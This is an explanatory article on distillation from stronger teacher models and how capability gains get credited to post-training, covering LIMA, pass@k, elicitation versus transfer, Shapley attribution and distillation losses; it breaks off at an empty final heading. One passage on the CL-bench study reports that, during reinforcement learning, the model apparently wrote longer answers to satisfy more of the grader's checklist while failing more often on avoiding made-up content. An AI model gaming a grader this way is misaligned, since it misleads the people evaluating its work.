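# Distillation from stronger models and the credit given to post-training

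## Background: training stages, teachers and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it in stages. The first and longest stage uses general text, and the later ones shape how the model answers questions and works through problems. In the later stages, developers often train the model on text generated by a stronger model, a practice known as distillation. When the new model then scores higher on a test, the gain appears at the later stage, although the stronger model may have acquired the ability in its own earlier training. How to credit such gains matters for the superficial alignment hypothesis, an older claim that the first stage supplies almost everything a model knows and can do.

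### The stages of training

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to follow one model's training from start to finish. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family, which was released with the data and intermediate models from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The table follows the "Think" version of the smaller model, which reasons in writing before it answers. The table counts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

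| Stage | What goes in | Other models that wrote some of it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code | None named | A model that continues text |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, with much mathematics, code and question answering | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, among others | The same kind of model, better at mathematics and code |
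| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | The base model, able to read about 65,000 tokens at once |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million prompts with example answers | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, among others | A model that writes out its reasoning and then answers |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | Qwen3 32B, among others | A model that leans towards the better kind of answer |
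| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, mostly with an automatic check | None: the model writes its own attempts | The finished model |

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of problem solving, because these help it predict. But when given a question, it may continue with a list of further questions instead of answering.

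Mid-training keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes it as a bridge between pretraining and post-training that uses curated blends of data, often including specialist material and instructions. In Olmo 3 7B, mid-training raised the average score on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, using less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining.

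Some of that rise depends on material made for post-training, much of it model-written. Ettinger and colleagues trained on one draft of the mixture with and without its instruction data and worked-out reasoning, holding the number of tokens constant. The mathematics average was 48.7 with them and 43.1 without. A "base model", the usual name for a model that has not yet entered post-training, may therefore already have been trained on another model's output. The practice has since moved even earlier in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), another openly documented family, used about 10 trillion synthetic (machine-generated) tokens in pretraining itself.

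Post-training covers everything after that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts followed by example answers. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, making each token of the answer more probable given the text before it. For one set of programming problems, the Olmo team generated up to 16 solutions per problem with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen group, and filtered them with test cases that GPT-4.1 had written. For chat and safety prompts, they used answers from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using other models this way is common. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe SFT data as mostly synthetic and warn that a very long SFT stage can reduce how much a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

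Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. A model can still learn from a teacher this way when imitating the teacher's answers no longer helps. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, but preference training that paired such answers with weaker ones improved it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works without example answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Outside information enters through the choice of problems and the results of these checks. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, Olmo 3 7B scored 57.6 after SFT, 62.7 after preference training and 64.6 after reinforcement learning. The 32B model scored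 66.2, 70.7 and 72.5 after the same three stages, and 78.1 when the team ran reinforcement learning for about three times as long.

The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained R1 with a small round of SFT on curated reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then more SFT, then reinforcement learning again. The second round of SFT used the best of the model's own earlier outputs, so the name of a stage doesn't reliably show whether a stronger model took part in it.

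### Teachers, students and reasoning traces

Developers train a student model on the outputs, probabilities or judgments of a teacher model. Distillation means training the student on the teacher's answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. A teacher need not be stronger than its student, but the difficulty of assigning credit arises mainly when it is.

Much of what teachers now supply consists of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a model might write that 1 and 100 make 101, that 2 and 99 do as well, and that there are fifty such pairs, so the total is 5,050. This trace offers a student a method that works for other sums too, rather than just one number to copy. Real traces are much longer, and developers usually cut them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, according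 to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026).

The same paper describes a now-common arrangement in which a very large reasoning model, such as the 671-billion-parameter R1, writes the traces and a much smaller model learns from them by SFT alone, with no reinforcement learning. The teacher did go through reinforcement learning, and whatever it learned there may reach the student through the traces.

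Developers sometimes attribute a rival's scores to distillation. Olmo 3 7B trails the Qwen 3 models of similar size on tests of knowledge, and Ettinger and colleagues think the main reason is that the Qwen group distilled its small models from its largest one. They report no experiment that isolates the effect.

### Counting successes with pass@k

A test score usually measures how often a model succeeds on its first attempt. To judge how much credit post-training deserves, it also helps to know whether the model could have succeeded with more attempts. Pass@k measures this, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it as the proportion of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

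Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k for a test is the average of this probability over the test's problems. If p is 1%, the model fails 256 times in a row with probability 0.99^256, or about 8%, so the probability that it solves the problem at least once is about 92%. If p is 0.1%, the probability of at least one success falls to about 23%.

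If training raises the success rate on that first problem from 1% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 59 percentage points, while pass@256 can rise only a little because it was already high. The high pass@256 before training shows that the model could already solve the problem, though it rarely did. Someone who looked only at pass@1 would conclude that the model had learned to solve it during training.

Researchers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a fixed number of samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the standard formula. If c out of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers among 256, the estimate for k = 64 is about 58%. The paper recommends using the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, because training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same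 time.

A model's average score on a test can also hide large differences in how well it does on individual problems. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that one 7B model, after SFT, scored 42.7% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 69.4% at pass@5. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, five attempts would have raised its score to about 94%. The lower actual score means the model solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever.

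### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis dates from May 2023. At the time, developers were turning base models into assistants with instruction datasets that ran to millions of examples, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is based on people's preferences between answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this training a strong base model needed. They hypothesized that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means only training a model to respond as a helpful assistant. If the hypothesis holds, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

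They assembled exactly 1,000, about 750,000 tokens in all:

- 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half of them on scientific and technical subjects
- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 pieces of short fiction and verse from a Reddit writing forum
- 50 examples from Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks
- 200 prompts that members of the team thought up and answered themselves

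Zhou and colleagues chose popular Stack Exchange answers and discarded those that were very short, very long or in the first person, so that the rest would sound like an assistant. They wrote their own answers in a consistent tone. None of the answers came from a stronger model. Other groups had by then begun to distil training data from existing assistants, and the team presented its hand-picked set as an alternative.

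Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on the 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared its answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4, then the leading model, in the other 57%. LIMA matched or beat Google's Bard in 58% of cases and OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca fine-tuned from the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples, a dataset that Zhou and colleagues count as distilled.

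The argument for the hypothesis was that a thousand examples cannot hold the facts and skills needed for 300 varied prompts, so a model that answers most of them well must have had those facts and skills before fine-tuning. Other results also supported it. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, the team rated 45% of answers excellent and 20% failures, close to the results on familiar kinds of prompt. In a separate experiment, training a 7B model on up to sixteen times as many examples from one source did not improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Adding 30 sample conversations, hardly enough to teach a model to converse from nothing, raised the share of excellent replies in extended dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%.

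This is good evidence about an assistant's manner but much weaker evidence about its ability to solve hard problems with definite answers, because the prompts were mostly open-ended and the judges chose the response they liked better. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. They also disclosed considerable contact between the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts, which may have made the test more familiar to the model than intended. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) later tested the claim on objective benchmarks, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restated it in bits of information.

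LIMA had one advantage over many later studies because people wrote its training answers. The model's abilities therefore had to come from LLaMA's pretraining or from a small set of human examples that can be inspected.

### A gain with more than one possible source

*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes how Microsoft trained a small general model, Phi-4-Mini, to reason at length. The original model scored 10.0, 71.8 and 36.9 on three reasoning benchmarks. After "Distill Fine-tuning", in which it learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, it scored 43.3, 89.3 and 48.3. Preference training then raised the scores to 50.0, 90.4 and 49.0.

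The report presents these figures as showing "the effectiveness of our training process", and elsewhere it credits "improved post-training" for the model's better instruction following. The scores did rise during post-training, but on the first benchmark, 33.3 of the 40 points gained came with fine-tuning on the distilled solutions. The initial score of 10.0 is compatible with two explanations for this gain. Phi-4-Mini may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally, say in one attempt out of a hundred, and the fine-tuning may only have made it succeed often. Or the solutions may have contained methods that it lacked and that the stronger model had learned in its own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

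## What it means to credit a gain to post-training

Crediting Phi-4-Mini's gain to post-training can mean two things. The causal claim is that the training run raised the score, which would otherwise have stayed at 10.0. The claim about origin is that the ability first arose in that run. School lessons cause a pupil to get better at long division, but long division did not originate in those lessons. Similarly, when a language model's score rises during post-training, the causal claim is usually true, but the claim about origin is often false if a stronger model supplied the training data.

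### Cause and origin

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, gave the causal claim an exact form. Let θ_K stand for the parameters of the finished model, and θ_K(0_S) for the parameters it would have had if its developers had skipped stage S and run the other stages as usual. If γ measures performance on a test input x, the effect of the stage is

τ = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

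The direct way to find the last term is to train the model again without the stage. Because this is expensive, Zhang and colleagues estimated the term using only records of the original run. For a Gemma-3 language model they fine-tuned on online comments in three stages, the estimates had correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the results of real retraining. The researchers leave open whether the method would work for large models.

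In another experiment, they removed every 4 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a classifier on the rest, except for one step where they showed it a single labelled 4. Their method gave that step a large positive effect on recognizing 4s. This is causally correct, since the classifier had no other chance to learn what a 4 looks like, but the information came from the image and its label, which existed before the run began. SFT on a teacher's solutions is similar, except that the "label" is a page of reasoning produced by another model's training.

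To test where a gain came from, developers would keep the SFT stage, with the same prompts and the same amount of training, but replace the teacher's answers with ones not derived from a stronger model. The part of the gain that disappears depended on the teacher. Skipping the stage altogether would also remove the practice, the answer format and the exposure to the subject, so it can't isolate the teacher's contribution.

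### Elicitation, transfer and creation

A gain can come about in three ways. Elicitation makes the model do reliably what the base model could already do within a practical number of attempts. Transfer depends on information that a teacher supplied and the base model lacked. Creation produces the ability through search, feedback or interaction in the student's own training, without a teacher supplying it.

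Suppose a base model solves 20 of 100 problems on its first attempt, and 60 after SFT on a teacher's reasoning traces. To measure elicitation, researchers could sample 256 answers per problem from the base model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the base model on those. If the resulting model solves 45, then 25 points of the 40-point gain did not require a teacher. The other 15 are the estimate of transfer.

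Testing for creation requires a separate run that uses reinforcement learning on the same problems, with an automatic check and no text or grades from another model. Suppose this run reaches 50, and the base model never solved the five additional problems in 256 attempts. Those five are evidence of creation. The student with a teacher may have learned to solve the same five from the traces. For that student they count as transfer, even though it could have learned to solve them without the teacher.

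These figures depend on the number of attempts per problem. With 10,000 attempts instead of 256, some of the gain that looked like creation or transfer would turn out to be elicitation. The figures also require the teacher's run and its substitute to differ only in who wrote the answers, which is hard to arrange because a model's own correct answers come disproportionately from the easier problems.

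The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by where the answers come from. "Off-policy" methods train on answers from outside the current model, and "on-policy" methods train on answers the model has just written. This distinction helps when looking for a teacher, but an "off-policy" label doesn't show that there was one, because it also covers human demonstrations and a model's own older outputs. The survey also distinguishes making useful behaviours easier to reach from improving behaviour already within reach, and notes that SFT can do either.

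### Accessible support and the four regimes

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) focuses on what a language model can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training. Asking whether a model could possibly produce a certain answer is of little use, because it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours the model can produce within these practical limits its accessible support. They define elicitation as post-training that makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creation as post-training that enlarges the set.

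They use a formula from statistical physics to show how much elicitation alone can do. Write p0(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x. Training favours responses with low "energy" E, which in reinforcement learning is simply the reward with its sign reversed. It also penalizes the model for moving away from p0, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that best balances the two is

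q*(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x) · exp(−E(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability as a starting weight, and training multiplies that weight by a factor that depends on the reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is right 1% of the time. With β at 0.2, the factor for a correct answer is e^5, or about 148. After rescaling, the model is right 60% of the time, the same rise as in the earlier pass@k example. If the base model had been right once in a billion attempts, the same factor would make it right about once in 7 million, which is still too rare to notice. A probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

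SFT fits the same formula if the energy is defined as E = −β log(p_demo/p0), where p_demo is the probability of a response among the demonstrations, the example answers used for training. Responses that are more common in the demonstrations than in the base model then gain weight. When the demonstrations contain responses to which the base model gives practically no probability, the ratio grows without limit and training no longer amounts to reweighting. Li and Liu place the boundary between elicitation and creation there. They describe four situations, or regimes:

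- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behaviour readily and the training examples cover it well. Training makes it steadier. Much instruction following, formatting and style belongs here.
- In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare on a single attempt but turns up under repeated sampling. Training can make it common.
- In barrier-crossing discovery, success depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling cannot reliably complete. Search, rewards for good intermediate steps, tools or interaction with an environment can get the model through them.
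- In unsupported regimes, neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts contain the behaviour. Training has nothing to copy or reward until someone brings in new information or a different model.

None of these regimes is specific to SFT or to reinforcement learning. The answers used in SFT may come from people, from the model's own filtered attempts, from a search program or from a stronger model. Li and Liu therefore call a comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning "ill-defined" if it leaves out the source of the demonstrations. If reinforcement learning beats SFT trained on a limited set of human answers, it may be because reinforcement learning had access to rare correct answers that the human set lacked. SFT on answers selected with the same reward would be a fairer comparison. When SFT uses a teacher's traces, it is SFT that has the additional information. Experiments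 that compare the two by pass@k have to account for these differences in information.

Li and Liu's criterion is limited as a way to trace where a method came from. It depends on whether the student's reach changed, and new information from outside can change it. A method that the student copied from a teacher and could never have found itself would therefore count as creation. That is a fair description of the student, which can now do something new. But if one large model discovers a method during reinforcement learning and ten small models learn it from its traces, all eleven cases count as creation, even though the method was discovered only once. Keeping transfer as a separate category avoids this.

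Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and they say that accessible support has no unique estimator. What counts as accessible depends on the base model, the sampling method, the test and the budget, so two groups could classify the same gain differently without either being wrong.

### A worked example from CL-bench

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran SFT and reinforcement learning both separately and together, so we can try to divide a real gain. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about long documents, and tested it on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 such tasks. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. What a model already knows hardly helps, since GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks without the documents, according to *CL-bench* (2026), the paper that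 introduced the test.

To make training data, Wu and colleagues had the language model GLM-5.2 rewrite 3,515 public documents with different names and numbers, so that a model could not answer from memory. GLM-5.2 also wrote the questions, each with a checklist of at least seven requirements. A teacher model then answered every question with and without the document, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the document made a large difference, leaving 9,625 examples.

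In the SFT stage, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the student wrote its own answers to the same questions, and Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model, graded them against the checklists. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on CL-bench and on CL-bench Life, a companion test with material from everyday life.

| Additional training | Teacher in SFT | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
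|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| SFT only | Qwen3.8-2.4T | 22.8 | 12.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3.8-2.4T | 24.6 | 13.8 |
| SFT only | GLM-5.2 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | GLM-5.2 | 24.5 | 9.1 |
| SFT only | Kimi-K3 | 19.7 | 10.4 |

Wu and colleagues sometimes call the model in the top row the "base", but it is not a base model in the usual sense, because Alibaba's Qwen group lists both pretraining and post-training among the completed stages of this public release. The starting score of 13.7 therefore already includes an earlier round of post-training, possibly with a teacher. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the group distilled the small models of an earlier generation from larger ones.

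The run that used only reinforcement learning also had help from other models. The student never saw another model's answers, but GLM-5.2 wrote the questions and checklists, the questions were selected using a teacher's results, and Qwen3.5-397B graded the student's answers. At least five requirements on each checklist had to cite specific values from the document, so the grades carried information about the right answers. This run's 3.2-point gain is therefore not a clean measure of what a student can achieve without a teacher.

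### Dividing the gain between the two stages

With Qwen3.8-2.4T as the teacher, SFT and reinforcement learning together raised the score by 10.9 points, from 13.7 to 24.6. SFT added 9.1 points to the released model's score, and reinforcement learning then added 1.8. Applied directly to the released model, reinforcement learning added 3.2 points. Crediting reinforcement learning first with those 3.2 points leaves 7.7 for SFT. The gains from applying each stage separately to the released model add up to 12.3 points, more than the combined gain of 10.9, so they partly overlap.

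A common way to settle such cases is to average over the possible orders. Reinforcement learning then receives (3.2 + 1.8)/2 = 2.5 points and SFT receives (9.1 + 7.7)/2 = 8.4, which add up to the full 10.9. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used it to divide improvements in image recognition between better algorithms, more computing power and more data, because the effects of these factors did not simply add up. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did the same for language models.

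The average for CL-bench assumes that the model would have reached 24.6 whichever stage came first. Wu and colleagues ran SFT only as the first stage, so the 7.7 points for SFT as the second stage were calculated by subtraction rather than measured. Other experiments give reason to doubt the assumption. *SRFT* (2025) tried both orders on reasoning tasks and found that SFT after reinforcement learning gave consistently worse results. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning could make a student much stronger and yet cause a later stage of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers token by token, to damage it. The paper concludes that the stages are not "independent sources of capability", because each one changes what the next has to work with.

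The differences are also small compared with the noise. If the 1,899 tasks were independent, each score would have a standard error of about one percentage point, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because many tasks share a document. The 9.1-point gain from SFT is far larger than this error, but the 1.4-point gap between 3.2 and 1.8 could be due to chance. The evidence for an order effect with this teacher is therefore weak, though the same arithmetic would apply to more certain numbers.

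Some of the 1.8 points may also reflect adaptation to the grader. Wu and colleagues copied the grading instructions for their reward word for word from the official evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the median answer grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens, and the model failed somewhat more often on requirements to avoid made-up content. Wu and colleagues suspect that it was writing more to satisfy more of the checklist.

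A training stage's share of the credit also depends on the test. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the student's score rose from 47.4 to 63.8 with SFT, then fell to 51.8 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning after SFT would therefore get a negative share of the gain on that test.

Choosing a baseline is also a problem for accounts of AI progress over longer periods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured benefit of better algorithms depends strongly on the amount of computing power and the reference point. Two changes that matter more at large scale, the move to the transformer architecture and a new balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains it estimated. Averaging over the possible orders in which changes are added divides the total gain among them, but each change's share still depends on the starting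 point.

### The same stage after a different teacher

The choice of teacher changed the division more than the order did. After SFT on GLM-5.2's answers, the student scored 19.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.5. That is a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 1.8 when the teacher was Qwen3.8-2.4T and the student, questions and reinforcement learning method were the same. Averaging over orders gives reinforcement learning about 4.0 of 10.8 points with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, or 37%, compared with 23% with Qwen3.8-2.4T. SFT on GLM-5.2's answers also seems to have made reinforcement learning more effective, since reinforcement learning on the released model gained only 3.2 points.

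Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes meets most of a task's requirements, since otherwise the grades give it little to learn from, and SFT brings the student to that point. If so, some of the 4.7 points depended on what GLM-5.2 had taught the student, even though the student gained them in a stage where it wrote all its own answers. Crediting each stage with the points gained during it would attribute all 4.7 points to reinforcement learning, while dividing them by origin would count at least some as transfer.

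*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) started reinforcement learning in mathematics from several distilled models and found that large differences between them shrank as training continued. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which the model with the better score after SFT ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. The score immediately after SFT is therefore a poor measure of how much a teacher has passed on.

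On CL-bench Life, reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two students. It raised the score of the one taught by Qwen3.8-2.4T from 12.6 to 13.8 and lowered the score of the one taught by GLM-5.2 from 10.4 to 9.1. Wu and colleagues connect this with the teachers' own scores on that test, 17.3 and 12.3, and think that a better teacher gives its student an advantage on tasks that differ from the training questions. The evidence is only suggestive, because there was one run for each teacher.

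A better teacher did not always produce a better student. Kimi-K3 had the highest CL-bench score of the three teachers, 27.0, but its student had the lowest score of the three students, 19.7. Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9 and its student 22.8. GLM-5.2, the weakest teacher, scored 20.9 and its student 19.8, almost the same as Kimi-K3's student.

The length of the reasoning probably explains this. Kimi-K3 reasoned for a median of 3,764 tokens per task and its student for 4,109, while Qwen3.8-2.4T used 7,850 and its student 7,626. Kimi-K3's student had learned to reason briefly like its teacher, but lacked the skill that made brief reasoning sufficient. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps to install a doorbell but gruffly refuses personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether the neighbour has one at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, gave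 practical advice and overlooked the personal part of the question. Qwen3.8-2.4T's student reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one and passed.

Longer reasoning might be a case of elicitation, if the released model already had the necessary skills and only needed to use them for longer. But it can't explain the whole gain, because GLM-5.2's student gained 6.1 points while reasoning for a median of 2,936 tokens, slightly fewer than the released model's 3,026. It is still unclear whether what that student learned was new to the model or something the model already did, but rarely.

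Training on a random 1,000 of the examples from Qwen3.8-2.4T raised the student's score to 20.2, a gain of 6.5 points compared with 9.1 from the full set. Such a large gain from so little data fits the idea that the student already had much of the ability and needed little training to use it, as Zhou and colleagues argued for LIMA. But each example contains a long piece of another model's reasoning, and a thousand of them could also teach a method. SFT on the released model's own best answers to the same questions would decide between these explanations, but the study's main results do not include such a run.

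### Distillation as a form of post-training

One can object that distillation is a kind of post-training, so crediting post-training with a distilled gain is not a mistake. The field's usage supports this. Zhao and colleagues include distillation among post-training methods, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes "Strong-to-Weak Distillation" in its chapter on post-training, as one of two core objectives.

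The objection is correct about cause. SFT caused the 9.1-point gain in Wu and colleagues' student, even though Qwen3.8-2.4T wrote the answers. A company that wants a better small model may not need to know more.

The objection does not make the claim about origin true, and some conclusions depend on that claim. *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that distillation gave the group's small models better results than the full four-stage post-training would have, in a tenth of the computing time. This was possible because larger models had already gone through the four stages and could serve as teachers. The developer of the strongest model in existence has no stronger teacher to use, so the gains of distilled models would overstate what post-training could do for that developer.

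Where an ability originates always depends on how far back one looks. People wrote the demonstrations for LIMA and most of the text used in pretraining, and a training stage can still deserve credit. But the superficial alignment hypothesis is about the stages of training, and a teacher has been through those stages too. The student's score would be the same whether the teacher learned a method in its own pretraining or discovered it through reinforcement learning. In the first case, the student's gain is no evidence that post-training can produce such a method. In the second, post-training did produce it, but in the teacher.

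## How a teacher's ability enters a student

A method that a teacher learned in training can reach a student as finished text, as token probabilities, or as problems and grades. Each route uses a different loss, the quantity that training reduces. The developer's report also lists the gain under a different heading for each route.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces

The most direct route is SFT on reasoning traces. The teacher writes a solution y* to a problem x, and the student learns to reproduce it. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, give the loss as

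L_SFT = −Σ_t log π_S(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

where π_S is the probability that the student gives to token t of the solution, after seeing the problem and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token that the student would have written with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest where the teacher wrote something the student would hardly ever have written.

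*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented examples. Its dataset has 1.2 million solved problems: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B generated the solutions. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model that had already been post-trained, on this data and used no reinforcement learning. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0 for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

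Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose the steps of their procedure. For each comparison they built a set of 31,600 examples, changed one part of the procedure, fine-tuned the same student and averaged its scores on eight tests. Other language models helped produce and select the questions before the teacher wrote anything. The mathematics questions came from a collection that a language model had generated. GPT-4.1-mini then answered the mathematics and science questions, and the team kept the questions with the longest answers, assuming these were harder. For programming, GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of the questions directly.

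The teacher then answered each remaining question 16 times. The 850,000 mathematics examples therefore cover only about 53,000 different questions, and most of the dataset is the teacher's reasoning. Removing doubtful solutions did not help. The student averaged 40.0 on the eight tests when trained on mathematics solutions that a GPT model had verified, and 41.6 when trained on a random selection of the same size. The team therefore kept all the solutions, including wrong ones.

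Changing the teacher had a much larger effect. The student averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests after learning from QwQ-32B, 64.8 after R1 and 49.0 after Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The training questions, also in mathematics, and the number of examples were the same, so this spread of more than 22 points comes from which model wrote the solutions. It doesn't measure the teacher's whole contribution, because no run trained the student on its own solutions.

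QwQ-32B was also not the strongest of the three teachers. R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 23 points on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. Similarly, when Woodward and colleagues taught a 7B model physics, the least proficient of their three teachers produced the best student, possibly because its traces were closest in length and style to what the student already wrote.

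The results table in Guha and colleagues lists only "SFT" as the training method for OpenThinker3-7B. It omits the training that turned its teacher, QwQ-32B, into a reasoning model, although the student's score depends on that training.

### Scoring the student's own text

During SFT, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write the answer y while the teacher only assigns probabilities to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, state the usual loss, which written out in full is

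L_OPD = average over y from π_S of (1/|y|) Σ_t Σ_v π_S(v) log [π_S(v)/π_T(v)]

At each position t, the inner sum compares the student's probability π_S(v) with the teacher's probability π_T(v) over every token v in the vocabulary, given the problem and what the student has written so far. This sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only if the two agree.

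The forward KL divergence swaps the roles of teacher and student, giving Σ_v π_T(v) log [π_T(v)/π_S(v)]. Averaged over many solutions sampled from the teacher, the SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a term that does not depend on the student, so SFT on teacher traces is a sampled version of forward KL.

The two can favour different students. Suppose that at some point in a problem, two next tokens each start a valid method and a third starts an error. The teacher gives each valid token a probability of 49.9% and the error 0.2%. The table compares a student that has settled on one method with a student that spreads its probability evenly.

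| Student's probabilities (method A, method B, error) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| One third each | 0.39 | 1.44 |

Forward KL penalizes the first student for neglecting method B. Reverse KL penalizes the second for making errors that the teacher avoids, but it penalizes a student little for dropping a method. It therefore concentrates the student on continuations in which the teacher is confident, which *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives as a reason for using it.

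The losses also differ in how they treat tokens that the student almost never writes. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 0.01%, SFT on teacher text pushes that token up strongly. Reverse KL scales its push by the student's probability, so the push is about 500 times weaker. On-policy distillation is therefore better suited to changing how often the student does things it already does than to introducing something it never does.

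In practice, developers often use a cheaper form of the loss that looks only at the tokens the student actually wrote. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, show that training then gives each token the score

A_t = log π_T(y_t) − log π_S(y_t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +1.4 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9. Reinforcement learning also uses such a score, called an advantage, and Ma and colleagues point out that existing reinforcement learning software needs no change other than using this one. A training stage can therefore run on this software, with the student writing its own attempts, and still consist entirely of learning from a teacher.

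Wang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. The teacher was a version of Qwen3-8B that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation improved the students quickly, but the gains then levelled off and sometimes reversed, especially when the teacher came from another model family. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving the students. Having the student write eight answers per problem instead of one did not raise the peak performance reached with distillation, so the limit seems to come from the teacher's signal rather than from sampling noise.

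### The teacher's part in reinforcement learning

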